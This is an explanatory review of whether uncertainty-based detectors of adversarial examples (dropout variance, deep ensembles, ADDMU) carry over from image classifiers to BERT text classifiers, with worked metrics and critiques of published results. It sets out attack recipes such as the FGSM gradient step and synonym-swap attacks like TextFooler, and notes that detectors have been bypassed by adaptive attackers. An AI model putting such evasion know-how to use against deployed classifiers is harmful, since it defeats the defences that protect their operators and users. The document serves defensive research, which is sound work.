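# Does uncertainty-based detection of adversarial examples carry over from images to text?

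## Adversarial examples in images and text, and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err, without changing its correct label for a human. By 2004, researchers had shown that such inputs could get past linear spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a picture could mislead deep image classifiers, and they introduced the name "adversarial examples" (National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2025).

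One defence against adversarial examples is to retrain the classifier to resist them. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which scores every input and flags it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. Many of the detectors that image researchers proposed from about 2017 onwards base this score on signs of model uncertainty. Some measure the spread of a network's outputs when some of its units are randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or the disagreement among separately trained networks. Others use geometric measures, such as how common the network's internal representation of the input is among training examples, or how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from that representation (local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID). By 2022 several groups had tried these signals on text classifiers, with mixed results.

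### A picture and a sentence

The stock illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result, a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon. The recipe takes one step:

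x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The attacker moves nearly every value by the same small amount ε in that direction. The altered picture x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no value changes by more than ε.

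A model can misclassify an adversarial example with high confidence. In the same experiments, a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Confidence here is softmax confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. Every classifier already computes this uncertainty signal, so it is the baseline that any more elaborate detector has to beat.

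*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of an attack on text. The original sentence comes from a film review about two misfits who "don't stand a chance alone, but together they are magnificent". The attack replaced "story" with "conte", "chance" with "opportunities" and "magnificent" with "opulent". A reader still recognises the clumsy result as praise, but the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

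The attacker had to swap whole words because of how text enters a model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, write this as tokens w₁, …, w_L becoming embeddings h₁, …, h_L. An image classifier receives the same number of pixels every time, but the length L varies from text to text. Film reviews in the IMDB collection average 262 words, and sentence pairs in MultiNLI, another common test set, average 34. Liu and colleagues capped them at 512 and 256 tokens, respectively.

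Most of the text experiments of 2022 used BERT, a language model whose smaller version passes the sequence through twelve layers. The output vector at the first position represents the whole text, and researchers also call this vector an embedding. Several detectors use it as input.

An image attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but words are discrete, so a text attack cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, point to two resulting difficulties. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot take a gradient with respect to a discrete input. An attacker can take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step from one embedding generally ends at a vector that belongs to no word. Some attacks then pick the nearest real word, while others search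 for replacements. One widely used search, which Raina and Gales employ, ranks the words by how much they matter to the prediction, then replaces them in that order with synonyms from a fixed list until it has changed a set number of words. The attack is then limited by the number of edits rather than by a norm, and a single swap may move the model's input much further than pixel noise does. A later section gives measurements of this difference.

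Attackers alter text at four levels. Liu and colleagues illustrate all four with the sentence about the misfits, and each altered version changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative.

| Level | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Misspells words | "story" becomes "sotry", "misfits" becomes "misifts" |
| Word | Swaps words for near-synonyms | "magnificent" becomes "opulent" |
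| Phrase | Rewrites the sentence with another structure | The opening becomes "Why don't you have two misfits" |
| Sentence | Leaves the original intact and appends text | "ready south hundred at size" and more words of that kind follow the full stop |

Raina and Gales exclude character-level attacks from their tests because, they argue, a spelling checker would catch them. Word-level attacks are harder to detect, and much of the evidence in the following sections concerns them.

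Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, concede that even for images there is no precise definition of when an input counts as adversarial. Researchers usually keep the change small under some norm and assume that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. Text needs a different way to check that the label is unchanged. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, define an adversarial example x* as one that changes the prediction, f(x*) ≠ f(x), and passes a list of checks, Cᵢ(x, x*) = 1 for every i. TextFooler, one of the attacks they use, checks that a replacement word is the same part of speech and that a sentence encoder rates the two sentences as similar. A text can pass such checks even though its correct label has changed. One attack in their test set replaced "bright" with "bad"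 in a review that had praised a film's sheen, and the classifier correctly switched from positive to negative. That text is not an adversarial example under the definition used here, but the test set counted it as one, so a detector was penalized for not flagging it.

### Why a fooled model should be unsure

All these detectors rest on roughly the same argument, which Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) set out for images in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements look like photographs of anything. Researchers picture this fraction as a thin curved surface, a manifold, inside the space of all arrangements. Moving along the surface produces other plausible pictures, and with enough care one can move from a picture of one class to a picture of another, which changes the true label. They argue that because an adversarial change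 keeps the true label the same, it is not a meaningful change and must have pushed the picture off the surface. The model saw no training data there, so its predictions should be less certain.

This is an assumption, as Feinman and colleagues acknowledge, and it has two parts that can fail separately. The first is that adversarial inputs lie away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs. Other researchers have suggested that the decision boundary, where the classifier's top class changes, is tilted and runs close to the training data. These explanations don't depend on the manifold picture, though they don't strictly rule it out.

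The second part is that a model is unsure wherever it lacks data. The "rubbish class" images that Smith and Gal discuss complicate this claim. These images depict nothing and lie far from all training data by any reasonable measure, yet networks classify them with high confidence. Distance from the data therefore does not guarantee low softmax confidence. Smith and Gal hoped that a better measure of uncertainty would capture what softmax confidence misses.

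Even if both parts hold, detection may be hard. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where an adversarial example might lie: far from the training examples of the wrongly predicted class, close to them and near the decision boundary, or close to them and well away from the boundary. A density estimate should expose the first kind but is of little help with the other two, so they added a second signal based on dropout.

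Yin and colleagues apply the argument from images to text almost unchanged, claiming that adversarial texts lie off the manifold of training data and that models are typically uncertain about them. Liu and colleagues expect an adversarial text to be further from its nearest training neighbour than a clean text is, but they caution that this gap may shrink because embeddings capture differences in meaning imperfectly and attackers edit words rather than vectors. None of these papers directly shows that plausible sentences form a manifold like the one people imagine for photographs.

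Smith and Gal separate two reasons a model can be unsure about an input. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which model parameters are right. It arises when the training data leave several versions of the model equally plausible and those versions disagree about the input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise inherent in the data and would remain however much data the model had seen. Smith and Gal's example is a coin flip, where even a perfect model gives heads a 50% probability.

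Only model uncertainty fits the argument about missing training data, and a simple case shows how to tell it apart from noise. Suppose ten plausible versions of a digit classifier receive a smudged figure that could be a 1 or a 7. If each version answers 50% for "1" and 50% for "7", they agree with one another, and the doubt belongs to the smudge. If five versions are certain of "1" and five are certain of "7", the average answer is again 50/50, but this time the versions contradict each other. The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how evenly it spreads over the classes, and the entropy of the average answer is one bit in both cases. The measure that Smith and Gal prefer is the mutual information,

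I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the smudge and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the quarrelling versions. A detector that relied on entropy alone would raise a false alarm over every honest but ambiguous digit.

Mutual information also has a weakness, because it can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. Attackers raise the probability of the wrong class, which lowers that entropy. An attack that makes the average prediction nearly certain therefore makes the mutual information low, however far the input is from the training data.

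For text, Yin and colleagues introduce a measure they call "data uncertainty". They keep one model fixed, randomly mask some of the input's tokens many times, and record how far the probability of the original prediction falls. This report calls the measure neighbourhood uncertainty, because the original name is easy to confuse with noise in the data. It captures how fragile a prediction is when the input changes a little, but not whether the correct label is ambiguous, and it does not compare different versions of the model.

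### Scores and their chance levels

Researchers test a detector on a mix of clean and adversarial inputs and count how many of each it flags. Yin and colleagues use a typical set-up for text. They take equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, and make the adversarial ones by attacking originals that are not in the clean set and that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of the clean texts.

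That 10% is the false positive rate (FPR). The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, combines model uncertainty with neighbourhood uncertainty. Against TextFooler attacks on BERT, using short film-review sentences from SST-2, it had a TPR of 67.1% at a false positive rate of 10%. The paper words its definition of TPR as the definition of precision. But with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, a true positive rate of 67.1% gives a precision of 67.1 / (67.1 + 10), or 87%, and an F1 of 75.8%. This F1 matches the one in the paper's results, so the published column must hold TPR in the ordinary sense.

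Unlike the results above, AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. ADDMU's AUC in the same test was 88.8%. A detector with a fairly high AUC can still miss most adversarial examples at a strict threshold. Yin and colleagues also tested RDE, a density-based detector, on far-boundary examples, which are adversarial examples that the fooled classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. RDE had an AUC of 81.5% but caught only 31.9% of them at an FPR of 10%.

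F1 is the measure most likely to mislead, because its chance level is not fixed. On a balanced test set, a detector that flags every input has a recall of 1, because it catches every attack, and a precision of 0.5, because half of what it flags is adversarial. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, even though it does not distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones.

| Measure, on a balanced test set | Flagging 10% of inputs at random | Flagging everything |
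|---|---|---|
| TPR | 10% | 100% |
| FPR | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 50% | 50% |

These levels change how two published results should be interpreted. Raina and Gales report the best F1 that each detector reaches at any threshold, so no detector can score lower than it would by flagging every input. Their detector based on perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) scores between 0.67 and 0.69 across five datasets. If their test sets are balanced, as they appear to be, this is barely better than flagging everything, which would score about 0.67.

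Yin and colleagues err in the other direction by treating an F1 of 50% as the level of random guessing, and so describe RDE's 45.0% on far-boundary examples as worse than random. Random guessing scores 50% when it flags half of all inputs, but only 17% when the threshold is set at an FPR of 10%, as it is here. RDE's TPR fell by about half on these examples, from 62.9% to 31.9%. This is a serious failure, but RDE still performed well above chance.

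### When attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in a test set may be adversarial, but attacks are presumably much rarer in a system that serves ordinary users. As attacks become rarer, precision drops sharply even if TPR and FPR stay the same.

ADDMU detects 67% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. On the balanced test set, this gives a precision of 87%, but if only one input in 100 were an attack, precision at the same threshold would fall to about 6%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector would flag 67 of the 100 adversarial ones and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 67 of its 1,057 alarms would be real. For even half of the alarms to be real at this TPR, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. Papers on text detectors seldom report TPR at such a low false positive rate.

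NIST describes a case with similar proportions, in which a commercial detector of phishing web pages passed the inputs it marked as uncertain to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs, or about 2%. The comparison is loose, because the detector flagged uncertain inputs to catch hard cases of every kind, not attacks in particular. Still, it shows how much work an uncertainty signal can create. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using a gradient method like the one above.

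None of these measures accounts for an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it. NIST considers detection no easier than building a robust defence, and notes that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. A good score against a fixed set of attacks is best read as an upper limit on how well the detector would do against such an attacker.

### Three senses of transfer

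A detection method can be said to transfer from images to text in three senses: its signal can be computed on text, it scores as well on text as on images, or it works for the reason originally given for images. The evidence for each is different.

Computing these signals on text is mostly an engineering problem. Dropout works in BERT as it does in an image network. Liu and colleagues compute LID on text by applying the unchanged formula to the first-position vector from each of BERT's twelve layers, which gives twelve numbers per text. A signal that needs an input of fixed size, or an input that can vary smoothly, would need more adaptation.

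Testing whether a signal works as well on text as on images requires the same measure, the same mix of clean and adversarial inputs, and softmax confidence on the same data as a baseline. In the SST-2 test where ADDMU reached an AUC of 88.8%, softmax confidence alone reached 88.0%. A reader who compared only the 88.8% with a figure from an image paper might conclude that uncertainty estimates carry over well to text, although most of that performance was possible without them.

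The reason a detector works is the hardest thing to establish, because it can succeed by accident. Many text attacks stop searching as soon as the prediction flips, so the resulting texts tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where the classifier's confidence is low. A detector may be picking up this low confidence, in which case its score would be little evidence of whether adversarial texts lie far from the training data. The same problem can arise with images, since Feinman and colleagues note that an iterative image attack can either stop at the first error or continue past it. Telling the explanations apart requires changing the attack so that it no longer favors low-confidence examples, then testing whether the detector still works.

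Raina and Gales make two of these kinds of claim. They report that detectors designed for images do not carry over well to text, which a table of scores can support or refute. They also attribute the failure to the discreteness of text. Testing that explanation requires an experiment that makes the input discrete or continuous while changing as little else as possible.

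## Dropout variance and ensemble disagreement in image classifiers

How much performance a detector loses in the move from images to text depends on how well it worked on images. Dropout-based detectors caught most adversarial examples in some image tests, but in others the network appeared more certain about adversarial images than clean ones. Much of the difference depends on how far the attack pushes an image past the decision boundary and how the detector measures the spread of the network's predictions.

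### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step the software picks some of the network's units at random and sets their outputs to zero, which keeps the network from overfitting. Normally the software switches dropout off after training, and the network then gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. For a picture x, the procedure is:

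1. Draw a random mask, a list of ones and zeros that decides which units stay on.
2. Pass x through the masked network and record the output pₜ, a list of class probabilities.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are T outputs.
4. Average the outputs into a mean prediction p̄, and measure how widely they spread around it.

Feinman and colleagues measured the spread, up to a constant factor, as

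U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ·pₜ − p̄·p̄

where p·p is the sum of the squared class probabilities. U adds up, over the classes, the variance of each class's probability across the passes, and it is zero when every pass gives the same output. They used 50 passes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt the detector and found that the exact number made little difference above 20.

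The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that this condition drastically limits where the detector can be used, because the newer technique of batch normalisation prevented overfitting better than dropout did. This objection is weaker for text, since BERT has dropout built in.

Bayesian statistics provides the reason for treating the spread of predictions across dropout masks as model uncertainty. A Bayesian keeps every plausible set of parameters rather than just one, weighting each by how well it fits the training data and some prior assumptions. This weighted collection is called the posterior, and computing it exactly for a large network is infeasible. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates the posterior of a related model, a deep Gaussian process. Applying each mask then amounts to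 drawing one plausible version of the network.

They illustrated the result with twelve pictures of a handwritten "1", each rotated further than the last. A small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits labelled the first five "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". They ran 100 passes on each picture. Around the middle of the rotation, the probability of the winning class varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the mask, so a single pass might have labelled a picture "5" with high confidence.

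### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The mutual information that the previous section introduced is one part of a sum. With T dropout passes,

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I

or, in words, predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. Expected entropy, the average doubt within a single pass, stands for ambiguity in the picture, and mutual information stands for model uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) had already used this quantity to choose which examples were most worth labelling, on the grounds that a label is most informative where plausible parameter settings disagree most.

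Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs makes three passes over each of two pictures:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" in the three passes | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Mean prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Expected entropy | 0.966 bits | 0.553 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.005 bits | 0.418 bits |
| Variance score U | 0.003 | 0.253 |

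Pictures A and B have the same mean prediction and predictive entropy, but picture B's mutual information is more than 80 times picture A's.

The variance score ranks the pictures the same way, and Smith and Gal show why. Approximating log p by p − 1 turns each term p log p in the mutual information into p² − p. The terms in p cancel because the passes average to the mean prediction, leaving the variance summed over the classes. In natural-log units, picture B's mutual information is 0.289, fairly close to its U of 0.253. The match is looser for probabilities near zero, where p − 1 approximates log p poorly. Still, the derivation gives some theoretical support to a score that Smith and Gal call ad hoc.

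One experiment compared predictive entropy and mutual information on pictures halfway between two digits, made in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, which looks like nothing in the training data. The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Averaging the compressed versions of two digits and rebuilding the result usually gives a plausible digit that could belong to either class. Across 3,000 halfway points, entropy was high for both kinds and could not separate them, but mutual information was clearly higher for the pixel blends. This is what we would expect from the argument about missing training data, at least on handwritten digits.

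### Detection rates on small pictures

Feinman and colleagues tested dropout on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used the one-step gradient attack from the previous section (FGSM), two attacks that alter selected pixels (JSMA and C&W), and two versions of BIM, which repeats the gradient step many times. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier errs, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond that point.

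For every adversarial picture, they also made a noisy one with a random change of matching size, and they counted both clean and noisy pictures as negatives. A detector that reacts to any disturbance would flag the noisy pictures too, which would lower its AUC. Yin and colleagues' test of ADDMU used only clean texts as negatives, so its AUC is not directly comparable with these.

The full detector combined dropout variance with a density score, which a later section covers. A logistic regression weighted the two signals, and it was trained on examples of the same attacks it was tested on. The detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, but these figures don't isolate the contribution of dropout variance.

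A better indication is how often dropout uncertainty was higher for an adversarial picture than for its original:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The BIM-B result on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the original argument. BIM-B changed the pictures more than four times as much as BIM-A did, yet dropout uncertainty rose for only 4% of them. The density score fell for 98.8% of the pictures, which suggests they had become less like the training examples of the predicted class. By this measure, the network had less relevant training data for these pictures, but its dropout passes agreed more.

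A simpler reading is that dropout variance reflects how close an image is to the decision boundary, where switching off a few units can change the predicted class. An attack that continues past the boundary removes the high variance, however strange the image has become. The combined detector still reached an AUC of 95.4% on these BIM-B images, but this must be largely due to the density score, because a detector that flagged high dropout variance alone would have mostly flagged the wrong images.

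Carlini and Wagner did test dropout alone. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples at a false positive rate below 1%. Against their own stronger attack, C&W, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, though they state no false positive rate beside these two figures. C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so its examples tend to end up near the boundary, where dropout should do well. (The attacker in these tests ignored the detector; a later section deals with attackers who do not.)

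### Confidence far from the data

Smith and Gal looked for places where dropout fails. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into two numbers, so that every point on a plane corresponds to an image. They then decoded the image at each point and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about it.

The uncertainty was reasonable near the training digits. Farther out, the map had "holes", regions where the reconstructed images were nonsense but the network was still confident. For example, it classified one meaningless scrawl as a "2" with high confidence.

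They trace the holes to dropout's crude approximation of the posterior. A network's posterior probably has many separate peaks, because quite different parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well. The fitting method penalises an approximation heavily for including settings that are unlikely under the true posterior, but only lightly for omitting plausible ones. Dropout therefore tends to cover the area around a single peak. Its passes are variations on one solution, so they can all make the same mistake where that solution extrapolates badly.

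Their experiment on photographs was more realistic than MNIST. They took a ResNet, a deep image classifier that others had trained on ImageNet, and retrained its final layers to tell cats from dogs. They applied dropout only in those layers and made 20 passes per picture. The negatives again included noisy pictures. MIM, the third attack in the table, is a variant of BIM that had recently won a competition. The AUCs below are for the smaller of the two attack sizes they tried:

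| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| FGSM | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| MIM | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

With only two classes, entropy always falls as the top probability rises, so the "dropout off" column is also the AUC of plain softmax confidence. Here it is worse than guessing. Predictive entropy with dropout is worse still, with an AUC of 7.1%. The network was nearly always more confident about a BIM picture than about a negative one, and a detector that flagged high confidence would have scored 92.9%. Smith and Gal suspect that the network found many of the ordinary pictures ambiguous, so their high entropy caused false alarms.

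Of the three measures, only mutual information was useful, and only modestly. Against FGSM, it performed close to chance. FGSM changed the label only about half the time, but excluding the failed attempts lowered the AUC to 49.7%.

Detection is not always easier on images than on text. Softmax confidence scored 88.0% on film-review sentences in Yin and colleagues' test, compared with 32% to 44% on cats and dogs. The attacks probably explain much of this gap. Unlike text attacks that stop as soon as the predicted label changes, BIM and MIM here left the network more confident than it was about ordinary photographs.

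### Training several networks

If dropout explores only one solution, an obvious remedy is to train several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as a default. Each starts from different random parameters and sees the whole training set in a different order. (Giving each network its own random sample of the data made results worse.) They also suggest adding adversarial examples to the training data, as an optional step. The ensemble's prediction p̄ is the average of the members' predictions, and its disagreement is

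Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far member m's prediction pₘ is from the average. Divided by the number of networks, this sum is exactly the mutual information from the worked example, with networks in place of dropout passes. The formula stays the same, and only the source of the plausible versions changes.

That change matters for unfamiliar inputs. The three researchers trained networks on MNIST digits and showed them pictures of letters. With dropout, the network remained highly confident about some of the letters. Adding networks to the ensemble raised its entropy on letters much faster than adding passes raised dropout's. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter "I", which is reasonable because it looks like a "1". *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis that attributes dropout's weaker performance to the high correlation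 between its passes, which fits Smith and Gal's explanation of the holes.

Letters are not adversarial examples, however, because nobody chose them to fool the network. Smith and Gal came a little closer to testing adversarial examples when they combined the forward passes of several dropout networks and found that this closed some of the holes on their map. They judged this by eye and left detection tests to later work. They also warn that an ensemble does not necessarily represent the true posterior.

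Ensemble disagreement can expose an adversarial example only if some members are not fooled by it. In one test, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the data, and adversarial images made for one fooled the other 98% of the time. An ensemble of two such networks could easily agree on the wrong answer. But images that transfer between networks need larger changes, roughly four times as large on CIFAR-10, so an ensemble may still catch attacks that make the smallest change possible.

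An ensemble of M networks also takes M times as much training and memory, while dropout needs only one set of parameters (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). For a classifier as large as BERT, the extra training and memory are substantial.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Both methods are still widely used for general uncertainty estimation. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) calls Monte Carlo dropout a popular baseline, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests it and deep ensembles alongside newer methods. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference* describes ensembles as widely regarded as the best in practice. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues formally that training an ensemble is a form of Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors had presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative,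 so this argument strengthens the case for reading ensemble disagreement as model uncertainty, though it does not make the disagreement any better at detecting attacks.

The newer evidence on adversarial inputs is thinner. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports one picture whose dropout uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 2.454 under a small attack and to 5.614 under a larger one. The network misclassified the picture both times. This agrees with most of the 2017 results, but one picture is not enough to estimate a detection rate. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) is less encouraging because it shows that small changes aimed at a Bayesian network's uncertainty stopped the network from separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

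The detection paper *AEGIS* (2026) describes dropout and ensembles as effective but computationally demanding, because they require repeated passes. It instead uses evidential learning, in which the network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, so a single pass gives both a prediction and an estimate of model uncertainty.

*USAD* (2026) tests whether a batch of pictures as a whole looks adversarial, rather than judging each picture separately, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 50 and pixel changes of at least 4/255 of the full brightness range, it detected essentially every adversarial batch. Its power was lower with smaller batches. The result is impressive for someone who receives many suspect pictures at once, but it cannot be compared with an AUC for single pictures, and the test would not help detect a single adversarial film review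 given to a text classifier.

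## Dropout variance and ensembles in text classifiers

*To BAN or not to BAN* (2020), a study of hate-speech detection, points out that Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining on BERT, which by default trains with 10% dropout in all its layers. Most of the evidence on whether the spread of the predictions exposes an adversarial text comes from ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues published in 2022. To their knowledge, they were the first to use the uncertainty of BERT-like models to detect adversarial examples.

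### How ADDMU scores a text

ADDMU computes two numbers for each text. One is model uncertainty, the variance of each class's probability over N dropout passes, averaged over the K classes:

MU(x) = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/N) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of class i in pass j, and p̄ᵢ is its mean over the passes. The score equals the variance score that Feinman and colleagues used on images, divided by K. For BERT, Yin and colleagues made 10 passes with a dropout rate of 20%, twice the usual rate in training.

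The other number is neighbourhood uncertainty, which is how far the original prediction falls short of certainty, on average, over M randomly masked copies of the text:

DU(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1 − p_y(xⱼ))

where y is the class that the model predicted for the unaltered text. Suppose the model calls a review positive, and three masked copies get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for "positive". The score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. For single texts, ADDMU uses 100 copies, 25 each at masking rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. For sentence pairs it uses 25 copies, all at 10%.

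Yin and colleagues report in an appendix that masking also helped the dropout score, so for BERT they averaged model uncertainty over ten copies of the text with 10% of the tokens masked. The published "model uncertainty" of BERT therefore mixes dropout variance with some sensitivity to masking. If each masked copy gets ten dropout passes, scoring one text takes 100 runs of BERT, while softmax confidence takes one.

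### Combining the two scores

The scores are on different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value, the share of clean texts that score at least as high. If 50 of 1,000 clean texts have a model uncertainty at least as high as the suspect text's, its p-value is 0.05. The clean texts come from the classifier's training data, which is questionable because a classifier tends to be surer of texts it has trained on. New clean texts may therefore get p-values that are too low.

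Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, turns two p-values into one. A clean text's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two p-values are also independent, the chance that their product is P or less is

P(1 − ln P)

With p-values of 0.05 and 0.10, the product P is 0.005 and ln P is −5.30, so the combined p-value is P(1 − ln P) = 0.005 × 6.30, or about 0.03. Textbooks usually compute −2 ln P, here 10.6, and look it up in a χ² distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives the same answer.

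Yin and colleagues leave out the factor of −2 and treat the product itself, 0.005, as the combined p-value, which makes it about six times too small. This does not affect their results, because the product P and the correct p-value P(1 − ln P) rank the texts in the same order, and a detector's AUC depends only on that order.

A more serious question is whether the two measures are independent. The paper does not test this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A clean text near the decision boundary is likely to change class both when some units are turned off and when some words are missing, so it should score high on both measures. For BERT, both scores also involve masking by design.

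In the extreme case, where a clean text's two p-values are always equal, a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean texts would flag 14%, and one meant to flag 1% would flag 3.6%. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests because they set the threshold by counting false alarms directly. Someone who set it from the combined p-value instead would get more false alarms than expected, and the excess is proportionally largest at the low rates that a working system needs.

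The two scores carry some separate information. Across all the BERT tests, including those on far-boundary examples, combining the scores gave the best result on 70 of 96 measures, while each score alone was best on 12. A retraining experiment also suggests that the scores differ, because the most useful training examples were high on one and low on the other. Yin and colleagues attacked held-out SST-2 sentences with TextFooler, split the 11,199 resulting adversarial texts into four equal groups by whether each score was high or low, and added one group at a time to BERT's training data. TextFooler had succeeded on 94.3% of its attempts against the original classifier. Adding the group with high model uncertainty and low neighbourhood uncertainty cut this to 85.1%, while adding the group that was low on both cut it only to 90.6%. Adding all 11,199 texts cut it to 87.4%, a smaller reduction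 than the best group achieved alone.

### Results on ordinary attacks

The tests covered four datasets. For SST-2 (film-review sentences) and Yelp (longer customer reviews), the task is to label each text positive or negative, and for AG News it is to assign one of four topics. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The main classifier was BERT. A smaller set of tests used RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained for longer and on more text.

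Yin and colleagues used four attacks. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms one by one until the prediction changes. BAE gets its replacement words from BERT. The other two attacks mainly change characters. TextBugger combines misspellings with synonyms, and the "Pruthi" attack, named after its first author, misspells words. On SNLI, the attacks altered only the second sentence of each pair.

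These are the AUCs for BERT against TextFooler:

| Signal | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 97.5% | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| Model uncertainty alone | 85.9% | 94.5% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Neighbourhood uncertainty alone | 87.8% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| ADDMU (both) | 88.8% | 98.6% | 91.6% | 89.7% |

ADDMU scores highest on every dataset, but on three of the four its lead over softmax confidence is about one point. On SST-2 the lead is 0.8 points, a very small gain for 200 runs of BERT. That test used about 1,290 adversarial texts, and by the usual formula an AUC estimated from that many has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because both detectors scored the same texts, and the results average three runs.

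Model uncertainty alone is worse than softmax confidence on three of the datasets. The gap is wider at a strict threshold. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean SST-2 sentences, model uncertainty detects 51.9% of the adversarial ones and softmax confidence detects 64.0%.

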